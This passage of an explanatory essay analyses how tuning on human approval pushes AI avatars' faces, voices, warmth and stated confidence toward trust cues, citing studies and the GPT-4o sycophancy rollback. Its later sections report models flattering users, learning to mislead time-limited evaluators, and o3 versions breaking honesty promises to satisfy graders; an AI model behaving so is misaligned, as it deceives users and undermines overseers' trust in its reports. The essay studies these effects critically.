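This is the original bell curve moved by $ws^2/\beta$. The quantity $ws^2$ is the covariance of the smile with the reward, meaning their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The calculation works the same way when the reward adds up many cues, so for any cue $c_j$

$$\text{shift in the mean of } c_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_j, r)}{\beta}$$

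If the smile and the reward each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.35, then $\beta = 0.5$ moves the average smile by 0.7 standard deviations, slightly more than best-of-16 selection does. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) likewise found that a covariance with the learned reward determines whether a model drifts toward or away from agreeing with users.

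The covariance also includes indirect effects. If clips with better lip synchronization also tend to have more smiling, rewarding synchronization alone will increase smiling.

Tuning the renderer of a relay system can make the avatar more and more likeable while its answers are wrong as often as before.

The formulas are most reliable for small shifts, because a refund agent whose smile kept widening would soon start to lose comparisons. Training can also change traits that the reward ignores. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes simulations in which a system has two equally rewarded ways to do a task, and training exaggerates whichever one the system happened to favor at the start. So even when selection on approval predicts no change in a trait, a particular training run may change it for unrelated reasons.

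### When a trust cue will drift

A cue can drift in this way only if it varies among the clips the generator makes. If the avatar never smiles, annotators can't prefer clips in which it does. This protection is incomplete, because training can also lead a model to produce things it didn't produce before. *PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, splits each training update into a part that favors existing variants and a part that moves toward new ones.

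Annotators' preferences can do little to change the face of an identity-preserving avatar such as HeyGen's, because the system has to copy a reference person's face. On an automatic measure of resemblance to that person, HeyGen's generated clips scored 0.84 and real footage scored 0.86. Preferences can change expression more, though HeyGen also trains the model to copy the person's own way of smiling and moving, and a separate system clones the voice.

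In Drama 3, the reference recordings largely determine whose voice it is, and before tuning on approval, Fish Audio froze the part of the model that adds fine acoustic detail. Pace, pauses and melody can probably change more than the basic sound of the voice, so a rising pitch like the one Ana heard could well become more common. When a company invents a person from scratch, tuning can change the face too. Mannering (2026) reports in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that tuning image generators on human preferences makes the faces they produce younger and more feminine.

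Drift also requires the cue to influence the choices the company collects. People respond to smiles when asked about trustworthiness, but they may respond less strongly when asked which clip looks more natural. Tuning on sales may select for trust cues more directly than tuning on annotators' opinions, since a customer usually has to believe a seller before buying.

A cue drifts only if the reward doesn't correct for it. Bu's team added a quality reward, based on human judgments, partly because a video can attract clicks by being clickbait. With only the click-based reward, the tuned videos beat the untuned ones in 61.0% of comparisons on predicted clicks and 51.7% on quality. With both rewards, the figures were 60.5% and 55.9%, so quality improved with little loss in predicted clicks.

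By the same arithmetic, holding a trust cue steady should sacrifice little of the gain in approval. In the best-of-16 example, subtracting 0.35 times the smile from the approval score leaves a score that is uncorrelated with smiling. Choosing by the corrected score raises approval by 1.65 standard deviations instead of 1.77, about 6% less, and leaves the average smile unchanged. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for agreement with users. A developer can correct only for cues it has measured, and it would first need to know which features of its avatars people read as signs of trustworthiness.

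## Has tuning on approval already pushed faces and voices toward these cues?

Whether approval tuning has already changed real avatars depends on what annotators choose. For faces, the fullest evidence is an October 2026 paper by Mannering and two colleagues at the University of Southampton. It traces one feature, attractiveness, from people's choices to the pictures that tuned generators make. Nobody seems to have done the same for voices, where the evidence comes in separate pieces.

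### Better-looking people, "better" pictures

Mannering's team analyzed answers from 47 people. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that AI had generated all of them, but two faces in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. Afterwards, all participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

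The researchers then looked only at the two real photographs in each set. Neither contained a generator's mistakes, so someone judging fidelity had little reason to favor the better-looking person. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006), and the bias was larger for aesthetics. However, they rated attractiveness after ranking, so ranking a face higher may have led them to call it attractive.

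The team replayed the participants' choices as a tournament to see what this could do to a public leaderboard. Leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a points system from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser. The researchers matched plainer real faces (average attractiveness 34) against more attractive AI faces (68) and ran the tournament 10,000 times in random order. The AI faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of matches. When the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54), they led by only 12 points.

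The second lead is smaller partly because the gap in attractiveness was smaller. Extending a straight line through the two results to equal attractiveness would give the AI faces a lead of roughly 19 points, or 53% of matches, so most of the 124 points probably came from looks. But the researchers built these matchups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, and they did not measure how much any existing leaderboard is distorted.

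### What preference models learned

The same team tested five preference models that developers use to tune or rank image generators. They used software to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 photographs. The attributes included a pointy nose, an oval face and "attractive", a label people had given to faces in the original dataset. Four edits per photograph for each of 40 attributes produced 16,000 images.

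Of all the attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five models (PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3) and fourth most strongly in ImageReward. As controls, the researchers included two scoring models that were not trained on human preference data, and these showed no such pattern.

Editing one attribute can accidentally change others, so Mannering's team also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five that was trained partly on real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets, which happens to be the correlation in the earlier best-of-16 example.

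ImageReward may be less biased because of how its developers collected their data. Their instructions emphasized fidelity and matching the text, and annotators described and scored each image before ranking it. When the researchers gave ImageReward a detailed caption for each face, it no longer scored attractive faces higher. HeyGen's annotators, who judge naturalness and resemblance to a real person, may likewise favor attractive faces less than people asked for their personal preference. But they probably still favor them somewhat. Mannering's team cites an experiment in which people briefly saw photographs, all of them real, and were more likely to call the attractive faces real.

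### What tuning did to the pictures

The researchers next used the preference model HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and used another preference model, PickScore, to tune a smaller generator that makes only faces. They estimated attractiveness with a separate model, which agreed with people's attractive-or-not labels 81% of the time. Estimated attractiveness rose over three rounds of training for both generators. The faces also became younger and more female, and the face-only generator often turned non-white faces into white ones.

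In another experiment, the team left the generators unchanged and adjusted the random noise from which each picture starts, keeping adjustments that raised the HPSv2.1 score. They asked for "a photo of an unattractive face". Faces from a generator called PixArt-α initially matched the request, averaging 0.15 on an attractiveness scale from 0 to 1, but averaged 0.87 after 20 steps of optimization. SDXL-Turbo's faces went from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to give higher scores to pictures that match the request, but its scores rose as the faces matched it less.

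In a smaller run of 300 PixArt-α images, a classifier's labels changed from male to female for 61 faces and from female to male for three. Nearly all the faces that moved to a different age group looked younger.

These generators are old by the standards of late 2026, but preference tuning is now common. Mannering's team checked the 18 models with downloadable weights on LMArena's image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had some form of preference tuning, three had none, and the documentation for the other five did not show whether they had any. Preference tuning probably contributes to the attractive faces that Alvero's team found in all 23 of its generators, though training on flattering stock photographs could have the same effect.

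### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering's team proposes that a picture's score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction adds a simple adjustment to the original score $S$:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Here $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness. A negative $\beta_0$ takes points away from better-looking faces. The team chooses the two $\beta$ values to minimize

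$$\lVert S-\hat{S}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. A larger $\lambda$ removes more of the bias but may change the scores more.

They tested this on 50,000 pictures from five generators, using 1,000 from each to set the correction and the other 9,000 to check it. The last two columns of the table show the results averaged over the five generators.

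| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness, edited photographs | Generated pictures, before correction | Generated pictures, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | not tested | not tested |

The correlations are lower for generated pictures, presumably because the pictures differ in many other ways. A correlation of 0.24 means that attractiveness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, so correcting for it would leave most of that variation intact.

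The team checked the corrected scores on existing pictures but did not report using them to tune a generator, which would be a more demanding test. The correction also inherits any bias in the model that predicts attractiveness. If annotators also favored smiles, tuning on the corrected score could still add smiles, except to the extent that smiling faces count as attractive.

### From attractiveness to trust

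A face can be attractive without looking trustworthy. In the ranking study, photographs that people rated as more trustworthy also tended to rank higher, but Mannering's team describes the evidence for this as weaker. The researchers did not ask anyone to rate how trustworthy faces looked before and after tuning.

It is tempting to reason that tuning favors attractive faces, people trust attractive faces, and so tuning favors trusted faces. Correlations don't chain together so reliably. If the reward correlates with attractiveness at $a$, and attractiveness with perceived trustworthiness at $b$, the correlation between the reward and perceived trustworthiness can lie anywhere in the range

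$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.35$, the value for HPSv3 on real photographs, and an illustrative $b$ of 0.6, the correlation between the reward and perceived trustworthiness could be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.96. If the two are related only through attractiveness, it is 0.21. A modest rise in perceived trustworthiness is therefore a reasonable guess, but someone would have to measure it.

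The other changes should have opposite effects on trust. People tend to find feminine faces more trustworthy, so the shift toward women's faces should help. But trustworthy-looking faces also tend to be older, and tuning made faces younger. The audit provides no evidence that smiling had a strong effect. It is one of the 40 attributes in the dataset, but not among the five that correlated most strongly with any model's score. These preference models therefore seem to reward good looks more than smiling, which is the cue a designer of trustworthy faces would try first.

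All of these pictures were also stills. An avatar like Ana's has expressions, eye movements and timing as well as a face, and people judging a video may reward different things.

### What listeners choose in a voice

Developers who tune voices have a practical reason to use people's preferences. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) reports that when researchers rewarded a speech generator mainly for producing words that software could transcribe correctly, errors fell, but the pitch became flat and listeners found the speech unnatural.

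Meta's researchers built a preference model to address such problems. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they collected 31,000 ratings of synthetic conversations. Raters scored how expressive the speech was, whether the expression suited the context, and how natural the intonation, pacing, breaths and hesitations sounded. They also rated how human-like the speech was overall. The model learned to describe the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel, reason about them in words and predict the ratings.

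Pitch mattered most to how well the model predicted people's ratings. On conversations from a system it had not trained on, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.465. The correlation fell by more than 0.12 when the researchers left pitch out of the model's training. Leaving out duration had a moderate effect, and leaving out loudness had a smaller one.

Shen and colleagues then used the model to tune one of Meta's own speech systems on 9,200 spoken prompts. In blind comparisons like those used for images, raters found the tuned system more natural 82% of the time and the original 12%, with the rest ties. The reward also covered what the system said. The paper names language complexity, awareness of context and spontaneity, but not factual accuracy. However, a more natural voice is not necessarily more trusted, and the comparisons did not measure trust.

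*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which features people like. The study used 120 replies that actors had improvised as support agents, some of them for an airline. Six commercial systems spoke the same words, each in eight voices. One group of listeners chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another chose the one they would rather talk to.

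Both groups tended to favor faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. Listeners choosing whom to talk to also favored more varied pitch and a steeper fall in pitch on the last word. These are correlations, since the researchers compared existing voices rather than altering one feature at a time.

The preference for a falling pitch doesn't fit well with the idea that approval tuning would give every agent a voice like Ana's. In the "hello" experiments, women's voices seemed more trustworthy when the pitch rose. But people say "hello" differently from "you have fourteen days", and a rise at the end of a statement can make it sound like a question. An avatar tuned on approval might learn to raise its pitch at the end of a greeting and lower it at the end of a promise. Varied pitch seems more likely to win both approval and trust. Schild's listeners were more willing to trust lively voices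 with money.

The question annotators answer also matters. When Girard and colleagues compared the systems with the original actors, listeners picked the system as more human 19% of the time but preferred to talk to it 36% of the time. They were about as willing to talk to the most popular system as to a person. So a company that tunes on "who would you rather talk to?" may get a voice that people like more but that sounds less human than one tuned on realism.

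### The same answers, read and heard

Voice can also change which answer people approve of. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts from real conversations with AI models, each with two possible answers. About nine people read each answer, and about nine others heard it in a neutral synthetic voice. For each prompt, the researchers checked which answer each group rated higher on average.

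The readers and listeners favored the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Panels of nine are imprecise, so they would sometimes disagree even if hearing an answer made no difference. Given the reliability of the two panels' average ratings, they would be expected to agree on up to about 78 prompts if their tastes were identical. The real maximum could be lower, because that reliability partly reflects differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. The two groups agreed more often when both had a clear favorite.

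Broukhim and colleagues found no general shift in one direction. Listeners and readers both preferred longer answers, but listeners less so. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used words such as "help" and "user", while readers more often mentioned detail. The disagreement was also greater for prompts that made sense only given the earlier conversation.

The result shows that a developer shouldn't tune a speaking avatar on choices that people made while reading. It also suggests that these choices depended on more than fixed properties of the words, such as accuracy, though many of the prompts may have had no single correct answer. The result can't show that a warm or rising voice wins approval, because both answers to a prompt had the same voice.

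### What speech leaderboards leave out

No published audit seems to have tested whether votes on public speech leaderboards favor a particular pitch, gender, accent or degree of warmth. Several leaderboards would hide a preference for one gender because they compare only voices of the same gender. Scale AI's leaderboard does this to remove that preference, according to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* (2026). Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* also does this, as do Anand, Sankar and colleagues in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026). Anand and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons in ten Indian languages and found that expressiveness and clear pronunciation best predicted which voice people preferred.

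Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, goes further on one of its leaderboards by having every system speak in the same cloned voices. Its page *Best Controlled Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* explains that this is done so that votes reflect the quality of the model and not the choice of voice. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports that there are eight voices, four American and four British. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company also runs a separate arena for providers' own voices. Comparing a system's results on the two might show how much it gains from its choice of voices, but not which features of those voices people like.

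These controls make the rankings fairer, but a business choosing a voice for its support agent isn't bound by them, and the choice can matter a lot. In the customer-service study, the variation between voices within one system was about three-quarters as large as the variation between systems.

Smaller studies outside the leaderboards hint at a preference for women's voices. In *MOS-Bias*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 39,000 quality ratings of speech, most of it synthetic, and found that men and women both rated female speakers about 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a test for an air-traffic training simulator in which listeners preferred the female voice from all three speech models. Neither result isolates gender, because the female voices may have been better made. Some of the simulator's listeners commented that the female voices sounded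 smoother.

The closest thing to an audit of warmth is a study of AI models that judge speech, which developers can use in place of human annotators. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models and compared five of them with 15 human listeners. The comparisons included recordings of the same speakers reading the same sentences in different moods. The numbers below count a tie as half a win.

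| Comparison | People's preference for the first | AI judges' average preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Louder or original volume | 61% | 58% |
| Happy or neutral | 41% | 53% |
| Sad or neutral | 22% | 40% |

When asked about naturalness and quality, people leaned toward the neutral delivery over the happy one, though not significantly. Three of the five judges significantly favored the happy delivery, so a developer who relied on them could end up with a more cheerful agent than human annotators would have chosen. Huo and colleagues found no consistent preference for male or female speakers, or for North American or British accents, but they caution that this holds only for their own clips.

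### One face for everyone, or one for each user

Several things work against avatars all drifting toward a single face and voice, which might happen if every developer tuned on the same tastes. Personal taste accounts for about as much of the variation in trustworthiness ratings as shared taste does, so no one face would suit everybody. Companies also want customers to recognize their agents, which is hard if a competitor's agent looks the same. Google and Meta already offer menus of faces and voices.

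Training methods also limit convergence. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, a cue's average can shift without its spread narrowing, as in the earlier calculation for smiles. Some developers also reward variety. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a speech generator trained with such a penalty and a reward that includes a term for diversity.

Developers who tune too hard on a reward model also get worse results. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a reward model scored generated speech at about 3.5 or higher and a human recording at 2.7. But the system tuned on that reward spoke slowly with long silences, and older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the study. A company that kept checking its avatars with real people would notice such a failure and stop tuning that way.

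These are good reasons to doubt that one face will take over, but weaker reasons to doubt that a particular cue will drift. A library could contain a hundred faces of different ages and races, all more attractive than the average person. The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces the shift but doesn't prevent it. In Mannering's experiments, the variety of faces did shrink, at least in age, gender and race.

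Personalization would bring more variety, since people want different things. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) works with groups of users whose preferences for a text assistant conflict. One group wants it to be warm, relaxed and occasionally funny, while another wants it to be professional, with no small talk and no pretending to be human.

How much a company could gain by fitting faces to individuals depends on how well it can predict their tastes. The earlier estimate, that the gain would be about 40% larger than from choosing one face for everyone, assumed that shared and personal taste vary equally and that the company knows each user's taste perfectly. If it can predict only a fraction $q$ of the variance in personal taste, the gain is $\sqrt{1+q}$ times as large as from one face for everyone, or about 12% more when $q$ is a quarter. A company with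 little data on its customers might reasonably use one face for everyone, but a company whose customers talk to its avatar every day could learn a lot about their tastes.

Personalized drift would also be harder to see. Suppose Ana trusts smiling faces and Ben trusts stoic ones. A system tuned to each of them would make Ana's avatar smile more and Ben's smile less. The average amount of smiling would stay the same, so somebody who checked only the average would miss both changes.

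## Do warmth, confidence and agreement in an AI's words work the same way?

An avatar can win trust through how it speaks as well as through its face. Suppose the airline's agent tells Ana, "I'm so sorry about your trip! You absolutely have fourteen days," and tells Ben, "I think it's fourteen days, but please check your fare." Ana's reply is warmer and more confident, so she may well trust it more than Ben trusts his.

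Changing a relay avatar's face doesn't change its answers. But a single language model produces the warmth, the confidence and the answer, so making it warmer can change what it tells Ana. Unlike the face, the model may also have some information about whether its answer is right.

### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to make the replies sound warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

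The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the three researchers work, gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models reject the idea, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and treat the idea as a possibility.

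The harm also depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |

So warmth was a misleading cue in this experiment. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and its warm version is wrong 27.4% of the time. If users encounter the two equally often, warmth and accuracy correlate at about −0.09. That correlation is weak, but a user who chose the warmer version would get wrong answers more often. Standard tests could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama did worse on one test.

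It is less certain that warmth itself caused all the extra errors. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used the same source of conversations and attributes much of the loss to the conversations, which differ from the models' earlier training data, rather than to the warm rewriting. Ibrahim's team had anticipated this objection and trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. But a concise style might improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the data. Taking the two studies together, I think warmth probably caused some of the extra errors, but not all of them.

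The true effect of warmth is probably smaller than 7.4 points but above zero, because *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also reports that a different method, reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy, weakened factual recall.

An airline would more likely make its agent warm by adding a paragraph of instructions than by retraining the model. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this too, and found smaller and less consistent losses. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 small and medium-sized models. The agreeable persona made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more likely to agree with users, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. A company would therefore need to test a friendly persona on its own model to find out whether it is harmful.

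Warmth can also be valuable in itself. If Ana is canceling a trip because her father has died, a kind reply may comfort her even though it contains no information about the fare rules. But warmth training reduced accuracy most for sad users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would preserve both qualities.

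### Agreement

Suppose Ana asks, "I have fourteen days, right?" An agent that says yes to please her is showing sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broader form of sycophancy, in which a model endorses what users have done, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had left trash hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

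Agreement is useful evidence only if it depends on whether the user is right. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged that the writer behaved badly. If a model endorsed 90 of 100 users who were in the right and 51 of 100 who were in the wrong, only 64% of the users it endorsed would be in the right. If it endorsed just 10 of those in the wrong, the figure would be 90%. If it endorsed everybody, its approval would be no evidence that a user was in the right.

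The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed to do one or the other. Participants who got agreement rated themselves more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more, though only by 6% to 9%, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that participants called the agreeable and disagreeable models objective about equally often.

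One of these experiments also gave participants the same verdict in either a friendly, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. In another experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed them just as much. When a reply tells users what they want to hear, labeling it as AI-written or making its tone more neutral may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

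The experiments probably overstate the effect of agreement somewhat, because they had no neutral condition. The live chats compared the agreeable model with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from people's reaction to being condemned.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said that tuning on approval helped make an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

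The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward can have this effect because tuning shifts a trait in proportion to its covariance with the total reward. If that reward is a weighted average of two signals, the trait's covariance with it is the same weighted average of its covariances with each signal. Suppose agreeing with the user has a covariance of −0.2 with the primary signal and +0.3 with the ratings (invented figures, since OpenAI published none). Tuning then makes the model agree less if the ratings carry less than 40% of the weight, and agree more above that.

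OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could block a launch measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who liked it. That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, which the training had just been changed to weight more heavily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive signals and released it. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

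An airline that tuned its avatar on customer ratings and then checked it with customer ratings would have the same blind spot.

### Convincing wrong answers

Approval tuning can also reward a model for arguing well when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of approval tuning. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Evaluators approved more answers from the tuned models, but those answers were barely more accurate. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The tuned models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence.

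Researchers who later tried to build on this work found serious problems with it. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

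Wen's team replied, in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that withholding the passage was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents. This defense is weak when a company gives its raters the relevant facts, but stronger for avatars. Someone choosing the more natural of two clips doesn't have the airline's fare rules, and neither does a customer who gives a thumbs-up straight after a chat. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence about approval tuning in general, but it illustrates what can happen when the people giving approval can't check the answers.

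Newer models may also learn to work out what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. It found that later versions more often did what the grader rewarded when users or developers wanted something else. A late version broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when its training documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty.

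### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from a model's words whether it is right. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this confidence using the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

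They looked at two properties of confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always says "I'm 80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Ana tell which answers to check.

People overestimated how often the models were right. They were worse than the models both at estimating this and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had useful information about their own errors, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it.

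Longer explanations made people more confident in answers without making the answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues fixed each answer before asking for a short or long explanation of it, so the extra words could not improve it. Length can still be related to accuracy when it is not manipulated this way. In Ibrahim's data, every extra 100 characters went with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower, perhaps because models wrote longer answers on subjects they handled well. A developer who lengthens answers to win approval would weaken any such link, because the added words would not make the answers more accurate. Length may affect trust less when an avatar speaks, since Broukhim's listeners preferred longer answers less strongly than readers did.

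The researchers also had the models open their explanations with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. These words affected people's estimates of whether an answer was right. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, those estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old now, so the gaps may have changed in size.

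### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can go further and train a model to state its confidence accurately. If they reward only correct answers, a wrong guess costs the model no more than admitting ignorance, so it learns to guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model gives both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on both. One such reward is

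$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

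Approval tuning can spoil this. Suppose people prefer confident answers, and developers add $\lambda q$ to the reward to reflect that preference. The best confidence to state becomes

$$q = p + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an agent that has a 70% chance of being right would claim 80%. It would claim certainty whenever its chance was 90% or more, so Ana could no longer tell a fairly safe answer from a nearly certain one.

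Even without pressure from approval, such training has limits. A model learns from the confidence levels it tries, so if it nearly always says 95%, it has little chance to learn that 60% would bring more reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples that widen the range of confidence it expresses. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models remain badly calibrated in many respects and that developers should make calibration a main target of training. A model also can't warn Ana about an error it has no sign of, such as one caused by a fare rule that changed after its training.

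An avatar would have to express its confidence in words that users understand. Researchers often tie phrases to fixed probability ranges. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), "likely" meant a 60% to 70% chance of being right and "almost certain" meant at least 90%. Ana doesn't know those ranges and might take "likely" to mean 90%.

Confident words are as easy to fake as a smile. The airline could instruct its agent always to sound sure, and Ana would then hear "absolutely" whether the model's chance of being right was 95% or 55%. But if the airline lets the agent's confidence vary, it can compare that confidence with how often the answers are right, and retrain the agent when the two don't match.

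## Does a trusted face or voice make people rely on an AI when it is wrong?

Ana lost her refund because she acted on a wrong answer. But if the same smile leads another customer to believe a correct answer, he saves twenty minutes of reading fare rules. Whether a trusted-looking avatar does harm overall therefore depends on which answers it leads people to accept, and few experiments on faces or voices record that.

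### Counting right and wrong answers separately

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's decisions into four outcomes, based on whether the advice was right and whether they followed it. Separating these outcomes matters because a change that makes people follow more right advice may also make them follow more wrong advice.

Suppose the airline's agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Users who see a neutral avatar accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Users who see an avatar that looks trustworthy accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The table also shows what happens if the agent is right only half the time.

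| Per 100 answers | Neutral avatar | Trusted-looking avatar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right: right answers used | 56 | 68 | +12 |
| 80 right: wrong answers used | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| 50 right: right answers used | 35 | 42.5 | +7.5 |
| 50 right: wrong answers used | 20 | 30 | +10 |

With the better agent, the face gets users 12 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, so it does harm if an accepted error costs more than three times what a right answer gains. With the worse agent, it does harm if an error costs more than three-quarters of that gain. More generally, if the agent is right with probability $p$, and the face raises acceptance of right answers by $\Delta_R$ and of wrong answers by $\Delta_W$, the face helps only when

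$$\frac{\text{cost of an accepted error}}{\text{gain from a right answer}} < \frac{p\,\Delta_R}{(1-p)\,\Delta_W}$$

For refunds, the ratio on the left side could be large. If a right answer saves a customer $5 worth of time and a wrong one loses her $200, the ratio is 40. For every hundred questions, the face would add $60 in savings and $800 in losses for users of the better agent. They would come out ahead only if the agent were right more than 98% of the time.

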